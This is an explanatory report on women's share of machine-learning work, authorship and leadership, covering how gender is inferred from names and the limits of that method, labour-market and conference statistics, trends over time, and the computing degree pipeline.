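# Women in machine learning: their share of the field, the reasons for it, and how research is recognised

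## Who counts as a machine-learning professional and how gender is measured

Machine learning is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that learn a task from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. It underlies chatbots, image generators, automatic translation and most of what companies now sell as artificial intelligence (AI). Women make up roughly a fifth to a quarter of the people who work in the field, depending on who is counted. Researchers disagree about why the share is that low and whether reviewers, readers and prize committees treat women's work differently from men's.

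A machine-learning professional is someone who builds or studies machine-learning systems for a living. At universities, professors run laboratories and doctoral students do much of the daily research. Companies employ research scientists, who publish much as academics do, and engineers, who build and maintain products and often publish nothing. Counts include undergraduates and master's students only once they publish or take a job in the field.

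Sources differ in whom they count as working in machine learning. Labour-market data cover "AI roles", meaning any job that the source classes as AI work, a much wider group than researchers. Studies of authors are narrower. *Voices of Her* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2023) covers 78,066 people who had a Google Scholar profile with an AI-related label and at least 100 citations. Google Scholar is a free index of academic papers. About 60% of these people were in academia. The criteria leave out beginners and most engineers. Studies of authors also miss people in companies who stop publishing. In the same data, 12% of those who had worked only in industry had stopped publishing since 2018, against 6% of the others.

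### From preprint to citation

Researchers in the field get credit mainly for their papers, and the order of the names matters. The first author is usually the person who did most of the work, often a doctoral student, and the last author is the senior person who led it. However, some subfields list authors alphabetically, as Nakajima, Sasaki and colleagues point out in *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (2026).

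Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences with fixed deadlines and short review periods, whereas most sciences rely on journals. Authors often post a preprint online, a version of the paper shared before or during review, usually on the free server arXiv. Of the field's top conferences, the easiest to study is the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), because its submission website, OpenReview, shows the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones.

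González-Márquez and Kobak (2024), in *Learning representations of learning representations*, collected 24,445 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2024. Reviewed papers got 3.7 reviews on average, each with a numerical score. Reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.40 between their scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. A paper's authors can reply to the reviews, and reviewers can then change their scores. An area chair, who is a more senior reviewer, then weighs the paper, the reviews and the reply and makes or recommends the decision. About 31% of submissions were accepted.

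Area chairs have the most discretion over papers with middling scores. In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) found 10,416 such papers among the about 27,000 at ICLR between 2019 and 2025 that had usable scores and a decision.

ICLR uses double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. However, the conference allows preprints, and anyone who has seen the arXiv version knows who wrote the paper. Ibrahim and his co-authors traced about 70% of the rejected borderline papers to a later record elsewhere. Once a paper is out, evaluators use its citations to judge people and institutions.

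### Asking, looking up and guessing

The most direct way to learn someone's gender is to ask. Researchers test every other method against self-report, but it is hard to collect from large groups. Ding and colleagues decided against asking the 78,066 people in their study, partly because of the labour and partly because those who answer may differ from those who do not. Employers hold personnel records, but outsiders usually cannot freely redistribute them or consistently link them to publications, according to *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities*.

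Researchers can also look people up. For *Comparing demographics of signatories to public letters on diversity*, online workers coded each person as a woman, a man or non-binary from names, pictures and text such as pronouns. This records how a stranger perceives a person's gender, and each person has to be coded by hand. Classifying photos with software would be faster, but Ding and colleagues rejected this as unethical, and *Reflections on Gender Analyses of Bibliographic Corpora* warns that it may add bias, particularly against darker-skinned women.

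Most large studies guess a researcher's gender from their first name. The software looks the name up in a reference list, such as American birth records, and returns the more common gender. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) uses the name Leslie to show the error built into this method. If 77% of the Leslies in the list are women, the software labels every Leslie a woman and gets 23% of them wrong. The likely gender can also depend on the country, as with Andrea, which is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy. Many studies set a confidence threshold and leave doubtful names unclassified, which reduces errors but leaves more people without a recorded gender.

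Inferring gender from names works well for European names. In *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026) tested three commercial services on the names of 11,999 marathon finishers who had stated their own gender. The best service, NamSor, was wrong for 0.4% of European runners, 13% of Asian runners and 23% of Chinese runners. Keeping only guesses with at least 90% confidence reduced wrong labels from 4.8% to 1.1% of the names that still had a label, but raised wrong and missing labels together from 4.8% to 21.7% of all names.

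Gender is hard to infer from Chinese names in academic databases. A given name written in Chinese characters may hint at gender, but the databases store it in Pinyin, the standard spelling in Latin letters. Pinyin gives many different characters the same spelling, including some that parents choose mostly for girls and others mostly for boys. Many names are neutral even in characters. In *How accurate are gender detection tools* (Sebo, 2022), two bilingual assistants checked 250 names and found that about half were not specific to either gender.

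His main test used 20,000 Pinyin given names of known gender, and NamSor mislabelled or failed to label 53% of them. It also undercounted women, whose names made up 40% of the list, while only 20% of the names NamSor labelled were labelled female. A study that forced a label onto every such name would have halved the measured share of women.

Better software can recover only part of this. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) took 10,000 Pinyin names, with ambiguous ones deliberately overrepresented, and calculated that a tool which always chose the more common gender for each name would still misclassify 20% of the people. They also tested two language models from 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 8% of the names and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28%, both with high accuracy. But on the names that both Haiku and the older service Genderize.io labelled, the two did equally well, so the apparent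 accuracy came largely from leaving difficult names unlabelled.

Lockhart and colleagues surveyed 19,924 authors in sociology, economics and communication and compared their answers with the genders Genderize.io inferred from their names. The overall error rate was 4.6%, but the tool misgendered 43% of Chinese women and 13% of Chinese men. It was somewhat more accurate for Korean scholars than for Chinese ones, and much more accurate for Japanese scholars. It misclassified all 139 non-binary respondents because it has only two labels, a limitation that better name lists would not fix.

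Guessing gender from names can still be useful for studying whether reviewers favour men, because the guess approximates the gender a reviewer would infer from the name. It is a poor substitute for asking people their gender when the aim is to count women.

### What the unclassified names do to a percentage

González-Márquez and Kobak could infer a gender for only 41.8% of ICLR first authors and 49.9% of last authors. They used gender, a package for the programming language R that relies on American records. When Pipal and colleagues ran the same package on the Pinyin names in their own data, it assigned a gender to 3.8% of them. The ICLR shares, such as 21% women among first authors in 2024, therefore describe only the authors whose names the package recognised, and the rest are disproportionately people with non-Western names.

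How far off could such a share be? Suppose a data set has 1,000 authors, the software classifies 500, and 18% of those, 90 people, are women. If 10% of the other 500 are women, that adds 50, and the true share is 140 in 1,000, or 14%. If 30% of them are women, that adds 150, and the true share is 24%. In general

$$s = c\,p + (1-c)\,q,$$

where $s$ is the true share, $c$ the fraction of authors classified, $p$ the share of women among them and $q$ the share among the rest. Nothing in the data fixes $q$. With no assumption about it at all, the example allows anything from 9% to 59%.

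Ding and colleagues classified 39,110 of their 78,066 researchers by gender and found that 18% of those classified were women. The unclassified researchers had similar citation counts and were only slightly younger, which suggests that the two groups are similar in seniority. The share of women could still differ greatly between them, because a group can match another in age and citations and still contain twice as many women.

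Other studies handle the gap by excluding some researchers. *The Effect of Gender Diversity on Scientific Team Impact* (2025) leaves out authors with the 60 most common Chinese and Korean surnames, and *Researcher Population Pyramids* (2025) leaves out Bangladesh, China, India and South Korea. The results are cleaner, but they no longer cover the whole field, of which Chinese researchers are a large and growing part.

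Ibrahim and his co-authors classified papers instead of people, and counted a paper as having a woman author if the software inferred at least one. One classifiable name is enough to place a paper, so their coverage is almost complete. However, a paper with one recognisably male name and four unclassified ones falls in the all-male group, even if some of those four authors are women.

### Low compared with whom

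Even an exact percentage is hard to interpret without a comparison group. If 20% of a prize's winners were women, that would be very low compared with the general population, which is about half women. Ding and colleagues found that women were 27% of classified researchers in natural language processing (the study of software that handles text and speech) and 13% in robotics, so the same 20% would be low for a language-processing prize and high for a robotics one.

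Comparing prizewinners with the whole population mostly shows how few women entered the field decades earlier, which the prize committee could not control. Comparing them with the people eligible to win comes closer to testing whether the committee was fair. But this comparison can also hide unfairness, because if editors or employers had already held women back, too few women would be eligible and the committee's choices would look fair.

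Comparisons between groups also need to measure gender the same way in both. Nakajima and colleagues report that 19% of the computer-science authors in their citation data are women, but their method assigned gender poorly to Chinese names, and many papers by Chinese authors dropped out of the data. Comparing that 19% with the share of women in a hand-checked list of prizewinners would mix a partial count with a complete one.

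### Raw, matched and experimental gaps

A raw gap is an unadjusted difference between two groups. In the data of Ding and colleagues, the median woman had 414 citations and the median researcher 475. Age explains part of this difference, since citations accumulate over time and women in the field are on average slightly younger. When researchers are compared at the same career stage, the gap varies by cohort. Among researchers 21 to 25 years past their first paper, women had slightly more citations by year 25 than the group as a whole (1,215 against 1,209). Among those 11 to 15 years past theirs, women had clearly fewer by year 15 (349 against 418).

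That second comparison is a simple version of matching, in which researchers compare cases that are alike in everything they can measure except the thing they are studying. Peer-review studies follow the same logic when they measure an equal-score gap, which is the difference in acceptance rates between groups whose papers got the same scores. Citation studies do too when they use reference models, which randomise a citation network to show what it would look like if gender played no part.

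Researchers have to judge which factors to match on, and they disagree. One candidate is homophily, the tendency to cite, hire or work with people like oneself. Another is the Matthew effect, which the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1968, in which well-known scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. The historian Margaret Rossiter used the term Matilda effect for overlooking women's scientific work or crediting it to men. If men became famous partly through the Matilda effect, matching papers on their authors' fame removes some of the bias the researcher set out to find. Matching on too little makes ordinary differences of topic or age look like bias.

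Experiments avoid most of this, because chance decides who gets which treatment. *The Legibility Gap* (Wang, Cervantez and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of evidence on one question. Some scientific papers now carry a citation diversity statement, which reports the estimated gender balance of the paper's reference list. Wang and colleagues matched 216 such papers with 432 similar papers that had none. Names that software classified as female made up 30.8% of the authors cited in papers with statements and 23.8% in those without. The share of names that the software could not classify as either gender was 8.6 percentage points lower in the papers with statements. The matching could not show that the statements caused these differences, because people who choose to write one may already have cited differently.

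In an experiment, 750 Americans picked scholars for a real advertising campaign. Before the final pick, a random half learned what percentage of their choices so far were women, and the others got feedback unrelated to gender. Learning the percentage raised the probability of picking a Western woman from 10.8% to 21.1%. For women from Eastern countries, the rise from 8.2% to 10.8% could have been due to chance.

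A second experiment drew 1,500 participants from China, South Korea, Italy and Germany to test whether Americans had found the Eastern names unfamiliar. The pattern held, and among the Chinese and Korean participants the feedback raised the share of picks going to Eastern women only from 8.1% to 9.0%. This makes unfamiliarity an unlikely explanation and points to the romanised spelling, which hides a name's gender from human readers much as it does from software. The experiments establish cause for people choosing scholars for an advertisement, but the evidence that authors choosing references behave the same way still comes from the matched comparison.

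## The share of women among AI workers, authors and executives

In most recent counts, women are about a quarter of the people with AI jobs or AI publications, and a smaller share of those who publish at leading conferences or run AI companies. The figures for workers come from online career profiles. LinkedIn released a detailed set in August 2026, and Carrier Management, an insurance trade magazine, reported further numbers from the same research. The World Economic Forum (2025) published a LinkedIn series going back to 2018. *AI's Missing Link* (2024), from the European technology policy think tank Interface, draws on a separate collection of 659 million profiles.

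The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives women's share of authors by country. González-Márquez and Kobak tracked that share at the ICLR conference from 2017 to 2024. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tracks it at the Brazilian Conference on Intelligent Systems, the country's main AI conference, from 2015 to 2025.

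| People in the count | Where | Year | Basis for gender | Women | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New hires into AI roles | United States | 2025 | Profile details or first name | 26% | LinkedIn |
| Holders of AI roles at AI companies | 27 countries | 2026 | Profile details or first name | 27% | Carrier Management |
| Top AI executives at AI companies | 27 countries | 2026 | Profile details or first name | 13% | LinkedIn |
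| LinkedIn members who list AI engineering skills | Worldwide | 2025 | Profile details or first name | 29.4% | World Economic Forum |
| AI professionals, by job title or skill | Worldwide | 2024 | First name | 22% | Interface |
| AI authors and inventors | 21 countries, without China | 2025 | Data company's records | 17.5% (Japan) to 32.3% (Saudi Arabia) | Stanford HAI |
| First and last authors at ICLR | Worldwide | 2024 | First name, where recognised | 21% and 18% | González-Márquez and Kobak |
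| First and last authors at BRACIS | Mostly Brazil | 2025 | First name, by language model | 10.6% and 18.9% | Almeida and colleagues |

### Workers

LinkedIn counts someone as AI talent if they have ever held a job that it classes as AI work, or if they show at least two AI engineering skills. In the United States, women made up 26% of hires into AI jobs in 2025 and 50% of hires into all other jobs.

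Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) shows that the 26% covers very different kinds of work. About half of data annotators, who label the examples that models learn from, are women, and the median listed pay for the job is $51,000. "Member of technical staff" is a common title in AI labs for people who do research and also write production software. Its median listed pay is $223,000, and 18% of new hires in 2025 were women. That 18% is the closest figure in these data to women's share of the people who build models at the leading labs. If the 26% includes annotators, as the breakdown implies, women's share of the people who design and train models is probably lower.

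The 50% figure is a high benchmark for AI because it includes nurses, teachers and shop staff. Worldwide, women hold 28.2% of jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and 47% of other jobs, according to the World Economic Forum. Women's 26% share of AI hiring in the United States is therefore about the same as their share of technical work in general, and much of the gap between 26% and 50% is probably the gap between technical jobs and other jobs.

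LinkedIn's second analysis, of about 15,000 companies in 27 countries, gives some support to this. The Persistent reported that, after adjustment for country, type of role and other factors, women's share was nearly 10 percentage points lower in AI jobs than in other jobs. That is less than half of the raw 24-point gap in American hiring. The comparison is only a rough guide to how much of the gap those factors explain, because the American figure covers one year's hires and the other covers the whole workforce in 27 countries.

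The same analysis found that women's share was about 5 percentage points lower at AI companies than at comparable firms, and that the gap was about 15 points wider in top executive posts than in lower ones. Fortune (2026) reported these differences as percentages rather than percentage points, which changes their meaning. For example, a share 10 percentage points below 40% is 30%, while a share 10% below it is 36%.

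In this analysis, an AI company is one where AI talent makes up at least a tenth of the workforce. Women held 27% of AI roles at these companies and 31% elsewhere. Some of the 4-point gap may reflect differences in the kinds of jobs, since a bank's AI team and an AI lab employ different mixes of people.

Interface built its count from public profiles collected by Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company. It kept 1,587,621 of 659 million people, selecting those who had ever held a job whose title contained a phrase such as "machine learning" or "computer vision", or whose profile included at least one of 11 skills, such as deep learning. Of those selected, 63% qualified through skills alone. Revelio's software had predicted about half of the matching skills from the rest of the profile, so perhaps three in ten people in the count had neither an AI job title nor a self-declared AI skill. The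 count also doesn't distinguish people who train models full time from those who list machine learning as a skill but never use it.

Revelio's profiles correspond to 94% of the labour force in the United States but only 25% in Germany, so the worldwide figure of 22% gives more weight to countries where more people keep public profiles.

The method of inferring gender from names probably matters more for the national figures. Revelio's model was trained on American social security records, and Interface counted anyone with a probability above 50% of being female as a woman. Only 2.1% of the people in the European Union data had no label. By this method, women make up more than 40% of AI professionals in Latvia and Finland, compared with 20.3% in Germany and 22.4% in Sweden. Interface suggested that Latvia's share might be explained by the Soviet tradition of women in science and recent equality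 policies, and Finland's by its general record on equality.

Names may explain part of it. Jānis is one of the most common men's names in Latvia, but Janis is a woman's name in the United States. Kari and Mika are men's names in Finland and mostly women's names in the United States. If the model took no account of country, it would have labelled many Latvian and Finnish men as women. Andrea is a man's name in Italy, so some of the 30.7% counted as women in Milan, the highest share among the large European AI cities, could also be men.

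Other data fit this suspicion. Stanford HAI puts women at 26.8% of AI authors and inventors in Finland, far below Interface's figure for AI workers there, while its shares for Germany (21.8%) and Sweden (24.9%) are close to Interface's. Degree statistics do not depend on guessing gender from names. In 2023, women earned 25% of new bachelor's degrees in information and communication technology in Finland and 21% in Latvia, according to the education chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. People also enter AI from mathematics, biology and other fields with more women, so women's share of AI workers could be higher than their share of these degrees, but a workforce that was more than 40% women would be surprising.

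The comparison with the general workforce is more reliable, at least in countries where names indicate gender more clearly. Portugal's workforce has almost equal numbers of men and women, but in AI men's share is 51 percentage points larger than women's, so women make up about a quarter of AI workers.

Several differences could explain why Interface's 22% is lower than LinkedIn's shares. LinkedIn requires two skills and Interface only one, and they cover different countries. Interface's threshold also means that almost every name must be labelled male or female, and Sebo's test on Chinese names showed that software can badly undercount women when the spelling hides their gender.

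### Authors

Stanford HAI's figures come from Zeki Data, a company that identifies people by their visible output, such as research papers, data sets and new models. In 2025 women were 28.0% of these people in India, 27.7% in the United States, 27.4% in the United Kingdom, 25.1% in France, 19.8% in Brazil, 18.6% in South Korea and 17.5% in Japan. Weighting each country by its number of authors and inventors gives an overall share of about 26.5%. The United States has the most influence on that average because it has 42% of the people. Saudi Arabia has the highest share, 32.3%, but only about 3,400 people. The data don't include China, although Stanford HAI ranks it first in the number of AI publications.

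Studies with stricter criteria for inclusion find a smaller share of women. At ICLR in 2024, women were 21% of first authors and 18% of last authors, among those whose names the software recognised. Women were also 18% of the scholars with at least 100 citations whom Ding and colleagues could classify. The three groups overlap only partly and the studies handled names differently, so the order of the figures is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

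Women's share also varies by subfield. *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026) cites two figures for natural language processing. A 2020 study by Saif Mohammad estimated that about 29% of authors were women. In 2017, the membership of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's professional body, was 24% women, 70% men and 6% unknown. Both figures are close to the 27% that Ding and colleagues found for the same field.

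González-Márquez and Kobak, by contrast, found no systematic differences in gender ratio between machine-learning subfields at ICLR. The two findings are compatible. ICLR's language papers are mostly machine-learning papers about language, whereas language-processing conferences also attract linguists, and robotics researchers, very few of whom are women, mostly publish elsewhere.

The pattern at the Brazilian conference differs from that at ICLR. Almeida and colleagues used a Brazilian language model, sabiazinho-4, to infer gender from authors' first names on 1,066 papers, and it could not do so for about 4% of names. Women were 13.8% of first authors on average over the 11 editions. The yearly share ranged from 8.2% in 2022 to 21.8% in 2023 and was 10.6% in 2025, with no clear trend. An average edition has about 97 papers, so chance alone would make the yearly share vary between roughly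 7% and 21%, and could explain most of the variation.

Women make up a larger share of last authors than of first authors in every edition of BRACIS. Their share of last authors averages 25.7%, but it fell from above 30% in 2015–2017 to 18.9% in 2025 and has been below 25% in every edition since 2018. This drop is too persistent to put down to chance. In Brazil the last author is often the student's supervisor, so the generation now supervising may include a larger share of women than the students it supervises. At ICLR, women are more common among first authors, so the younger generation there appears to include the larger share of women.

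Women were first authors of 8.3% of the papers that BRACIS nominated for its best-paper award, compared with 13.3% of all papers. That is four of the 48 known nominees, when a proportionate share would have been about six. Chance could easily produce a difference of this size.

In the United States, women earned 27% of bachelor's degrees, 36% of master's degrees and 31% of doctorates in AI software subjects in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, which counts mathematics and general programming among those subjects. Women's 26% share of AI hires is close to their share of the bachelor's degrees and well below their share of the master's degrees. However, two-thirds of the master's graduates were not US residents, and many of them may never enter the American job market.

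The share of women among AI professors is harder to determine. Stanford HAI compares the roughly 6,700 computing faculty in the United States and Canada with American faculty as a whole, and finds that women of every racial and ethnic group except Asian women are underrepresented in computing. However, it reports ratios that can't be converted into a simple percentage, and they cover all of computing, not just AI.

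### Executives

The 13% is women's share of the C-suite, the most senior posts such as chief executive and chief technology officer, at AI companies with at least 50 LinkedIn members. Carrier Management compares it with about 19% in sectors outside AI and with 22% for the C-suite across technology, information and media, a figure from a World Economic Forum report of June 2026. Business Chief's *Women's Leadership Growth Stalls Across Global Markets* reports that women are 44% of the workforce and 31% of leaders in LinkedIn's data for all industries. "Leaders" is a much wider group than the C-suite, so the 31% is not directly comparable with the 13%.

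Subtracting LinkedIn's three adjusted gaps (15 points for the C-suite, 10 for AI jobs and 5 for AI companies) from 44% leaves 14%, close to the observed 13%. Adjusted gaps do not strictly add up to a raw share, so this gives only a rough idea of how much each step contributes. Half of the total drop comes from the C-suite step, which women outside AI also face.

Interface reached a similar figure from different data. It found that women make up about 29% of entry-level AI workers and under 15% of senior executives. The World Economic Forum gives just over 12% for executives across STEM. Across the three counts, which use different definitions, women hold between one in seven and one in eight of the top posts.

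The fall from 29% to under 15% has at least two possible explanations. Senior people are older and may have entered the field when fewer women did. Alternatively, companies may promote women less often or lose more of them along the way. Interface leans towards the second explanation and, drawing on earlier research about STEM careers, lists bias in hiring and promotion, harassment and caregiving among the causes. Its own data cover a single year and cannot separate the two explanations. Revelio's seniority score is also partly based on age, so rank partly reflects generation.

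Stanford HAI found that the share of women among AI authors and inventors has barely changed since 2010, which somewhat weakens the argument that few executives are women because executives entered the field earlier. If the share of women among new entrants was about the same in 2010 as in 2025, age can explain only a small part of the gap among executives who started in that period. It could still explain more among those who started in the 1990s. Many executives of young AI companies are also founders who were not promoted into their jobs, so the share of women among them depends on who starts companies and who gets funding.

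According to Business Chief, LinkedIn's figures show that women's share of leaders across all industries grew by 0.4% a year from 2015 to 2022 and by 0.3% in total since then. It stalled or fell in 62% of the countries surveyed.

### Whether the share is rising

Measuring how women's share of AI has changed requires a series that counts the same kind of people in the same way each year, and the available series show different trends. The share has risen among people who list AI skills on LinkedIn and among ICLR authors, but has stayed flat among the wider group of AI authors and inventors.

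Women made up 23.5% of LinkedIn members with AI engineering skills in 2018 and 29.4% in 2025, according to the World Economic Forum. The gap between men and women narrowed in 74 of the 75 economies covered by its *Gender Parity in the Intelligent Age* (2025). This is the broadest evidence of progress, but it depends on what people choose to put on their profiles. Women may under-report their AI skills, according to the same report. If they have become more willing to list skills they already had, their share would rise without any change in who does the work. Many people in other occupations, which often employ more women than software engineering does, have also added AI skills to their profiles in recent years.

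At ICLR, the share of women among first authors rose from 11% in 2017 to 21% in 2024, and the share among last authors rose from 10% to 18%. The levels are uncertain because the software recognised fewer than half of the names. The rise is more reliable because the same software, which missed the same kinds of names, produced every figure, although a change in which countries' authors it recognised could also have contributed.

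In contrast, Stanford HAI found that the male–female ratio stayed flat in almost all of 21 countries from 2010 to 2025, while the number of people in AI grew greatly. Both findings can be right, because ICLR started with a share of women far below that of the wider field, and its 21% in 2024 was still below the 26.5% average across Stanford HAI's countries. ICLR may have been catching up with a field whose own share of women was barely changing. The share of women among first authors at BRACIS did not rise in the same way, and Brazil as a whole is one of the three most male countries in Stanford HAI's data.

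*Gender Trends in Computer Science Authorship* (Wang, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2021) examined 11.8 million computer science papers published up to 2019. It gave each author's name a probability of belonging to a woman, so an author called Taylor counted as 0.55 of a woman and 0.45 of a man. It found that the share of women had grown over five decades but that the growth had slowed in recent years.

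They then projected the trend forward, assuming that the share follows an S-shaped curve and levels off somewhere between 30% and 100%. On average, the projection reached 45%, which they counted as parity, around 2124. The earliest date in the 95% confidence range was 2065. A date a century away is too distant to take literally, and they did not, but the slowdown is informative.

It is also unlikely to come only from the growing number of East Asian authors, whose romanised names are often ambiguous in gender to the software. This method adds nearly 0.5 to the count of women for each ambiguous name. Since women are well under half of the field, more such names should have raised their measured share. Wang, Stanovsky and colleagues expected that correcting for the low share of women in computer science would make the projection more pessimistic.

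In August 2026, Axios wrote that the AI boom "is widening the divide", and CBS News' *Women are being left behind in high-paying AI jobs boom* (2026) said that it was exacerbating an existing gap. Both relied on LinkedIn's hiring figures for a single year, which cannot show a change over time. The figures do support a narrower version of the claim. AI jobs are multiplying and the typical listing offers $177,000, against $80,000 for other jobs, so even if women's share stays at 26%, men will get most of a growing number of high-paying jobs.

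Comparing figures from different sources can give a misleading trend. LinkedIn's data put women at 22% of AI professionals in 2018, and in 2024 Interface also arrived at 22%, a figure The National (2025) repeated in an opinion article. The two figures don't show that the share was unchanged over those six years, because they are based on different profiles and definitions. LinkedIn's later series also gives 23.5% for 2018, not 22%.

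### The origin of the 12% figure

The claim that only 12% of AI researchers are women still circulates, for example on *A Data Story*, an anonymous web page that lists UNESCO among its sources. The figure appears to go back to 2018, when the magazine *Wired* and the Canadian company Element AI estimated the share of women among contributors to three leading machine-learning conferences in 2017.

The figure was reasonable for that group and year. González-Márquez and Kobak later found that women made up 11% of first authors and 10% of last authors at ICLR in 2017. But the earlier figure never covered all AI researchers, and it is now out of date even for the leading conferences.

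*A Data Story* also uses the 12% as the last stage of what it calls a leaky pipeline. It lists women as 35% of STEM graduates, 28% of the workforce, 24% of managers and 12% of AI researchers, and treats the 23-point fall as women who dropped out along the way. But these are four separate groups, and AI research is not the stage after management. Measuring how many women leave would require following the same graduates from their degrees into their careers.

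## Why fewer women than men enter machine learning

Most people who build or study machine-learning systems have a degree in computing or a related subject, and many researchers also have a doctorate. In the United States, women make up about a quarter of the people at each stage from the bachelor's degree to the first university post. Their share falls most before this, between childhood and the start of college, and falls again by a smaller amount among senior professors. The reasons for the gap must therefore lie mostly in what happens before 18, or in what teenagers expect of the field.

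The most detailed figures come from the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, a yearly survey of departments in the United States and Canada that grant doctorates in computing. Departments report the gender of their own students and staff, so it is not guessed from names. The gender figures describe computing as a whole, although AI and machine learning are the most common specialties among new doctoral graduates. The table draws on the chapters *Bachelor’s Programs*, *Master’s Programs*, *Doctoral Programs*, *Faculty Growth & Attrition* and *Faculty Demographics*. Its rows for degrees and students cover only computer science, while those for applications, offers and staff also include computer engineering and information science.

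| Step | Women | Number with known gender |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's students | 24.4% | 149,937 |
| Bachelor's degrees | 25.1% | 36,494 |
| Master's degrees | 28.1% | 21,817 |
| Applications to doctoral programmes | 23.8% | 40,453 |
| Offers from doctoral programmes | 26.4% | 5,187 |
| New doctoral students | 24.0% | 2,472 |
| Doctorates | 23.6% | 1,757 |
| Postdoctoral researchers | 27.6% | 421 |
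| Newly hired assistant professors | 25.8% | 229 |
| All assistant professors | 28.3% | 1,497 |
| Associate professors | 23.2% | 1,214 |
| Full professors | 20.3% | 1,884 |

### Where the share falls and where it stays low

In American schools, girls' share of computing classes falls as the classes become optional. The education non-profit Code.org reported in 2023 that girls were about half of the pupils taking computer science in elementary school, 44% in middle school and under a third in high school.

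The gap is close to its final size by the start of college. Fortune (2015), reporting on a study by the American Association of University Women, wrote that one in five young men but only one in 17 young women planned to major in engineering or computing. Women would have been 23% of those with such plans if equal numbers of men and women had started college, and the true figure was probably a few points higher because more women than men go to college in the United States. According to the same article, about 40% of both men and women who start a computing major go on to work in the profession. These figures are over a decade old and the first one includes engineering, but they fit the current survey, in which women's share of bachelor's degrees is almost the same as their share of bachelor's students.

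Before 1970, women earned between 10% and 15% of computer science bachelor's degrees. According to the writer Dror Poleg in *Women in Computer Science*, their share peaked at 37% in 1984, fell to a low of under 18% two decades later, and recovered to the low twenties by 2022. In California, women's share rose only from nearly 16% in 2009–10 to about 23% in 2022–23, despite programmes costing millions of dollars to attract more women, according to CalMatters (2025).

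Women's higher share of master's degrees comes from foreign students. About 31% of foreign students who earned a master's degree in computer science were women, compared with 23% of American residents.

Doctoral admissions do not lower women's share. Departments made an offer on 14.2% of women's applications and 12.4% of men's. Among domestic applicants the difference was larger, at 18.9% against 13.7%. These figures count applications, and one person may send many. They are also not adjusted for grades or research experience, so they cannot show whether departments favoured women or women applied with stronger records. Women's share of doctorates awarded has stayed roughly flat for five years.

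About 62% of new doctorate holders with a known destination went into industry and 32% into academia, but the survey does not split those figures by gender. On LinkedIn, women made up 18% of newly hired members of technical staff, which is below their share of doctorates, although many people with that job title have no doctorate.

In academia, women's share does not fall at the point of hiring. Women were 59 of the 229 newly hired assistant professors with a known gender, and 54 would have matched their share of new doctorates. Their share is lower at each of the next two ranks, associate and full professor, which are usually permanent posts. This is partly because most full professors finished their doctorates when fewer women earned them. In departments that answered the survey every year, women's share of full professors rose from 16.1% in 2020 to 20.1% in 2025.

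Associate professors are a possible exception to this slow improvement. The number of women at that rank grew by 21.3% in five years, while the rank as a whole grew by 25.4%, so women's share fell. Some women may have been promoted to full professor, and others may have left their universities. The Computing Research Association does not publish promotions or departures by gender, so it is unclear from its data how much each contributed.

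### The fall in computing enrolment

Enrolment in computing has been shrinking since 2025, and the undergraduate decline steepened in fall 2026. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reported declines of 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students. A year earlier, the Clearinghouse had reported declines of 3.6% to 14.0%, depending on institution type and level of study.

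The latest figures for computing by gender are from the Taulbee Survey, which predates the 2026 fall. The highlights of the 2026 release do not include this breakdown. In the survey's consistent group of departments, women's share of bachelor's students in computer science rose from 20.7% in 2020 to 23.3% in 2024. In 2025 the number of women fell by 6% and total enrolment by 4.1%, which would cut the share by about half a percentage point.

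If the number of women again fell about one and a half times as fast as the total, the much larger drop of 2026 would reduce their share of bachelor's students from 24.4% to about 23%. If men and women left at the same rate, their share would not change. Either way, the change would be much smaller than the one that followed 1984.

Women lost more ground in master's programmes, where their enrolment fell by 34% in 2025 while total enrolment fell by 26%, reducing their share from about 29% to 26%. The Computing Research Association attributes the overall decline mainly to tighter restrictions on student visas. Two-thirds of the women in these programmes are foreign students, compared with just over half of the men, so fewer visas would reduce women's share even if consulates treated men and women alike. As a rough estimate, if only foreign students had left, and at the same rate for both sexes,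 the number of women would have fallen by about 29%, so the rest of the 34% fall needs another explanation.

The number of women starting a doctoral programme in computer science fell by 22%, compared with 15% for all new students. But departments left the gender of more students unrecorded than the year before, which probably exaggerates the fall among women.

### Interests in things and in people

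Men on average prefer working with things, such as machines and tools, and women on average prefer working with people. In *Men and Things, Women and People* (2009), Rong Su, James Rounds and Patrick Ian Armstrong combined the results of 47 questionnaires in which about 500,000 people said how much they would enjoy various activities and jobs. The average man and the average woman differed by 0.93 standard deviations on the scale from people to things, one of the largest average differences between the sexes in psychology. If scores follow a bell curve, 82% of men are closer to the things end of the scale than the average woman is.

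A difference of this size could produce the gap in computing without any other cause. Suppose a field attracted everyone who was more interested in things than the average man. Half of men and 18% of women would qualify, so women would make up 26% of the field. The match with the actual share is partly luck, because the cut-off is arbitrary and many people choose jobs for other reasons.

In *All STEM Fields Are Not Created Equal* (2015), Su and Rounds found that women were scarcer in fields whose work centred on things, and that the level of mathematical ability a field required did not explain its gender balance. The Taulbee Survey shows a similar pattern within computing. Women earned 18% of bachelor's degrees in computer engineering, 25% in computer science and 40% in information, a field that studies how people and organisations use technology. At master's level, they earned 51% of information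 degrees.

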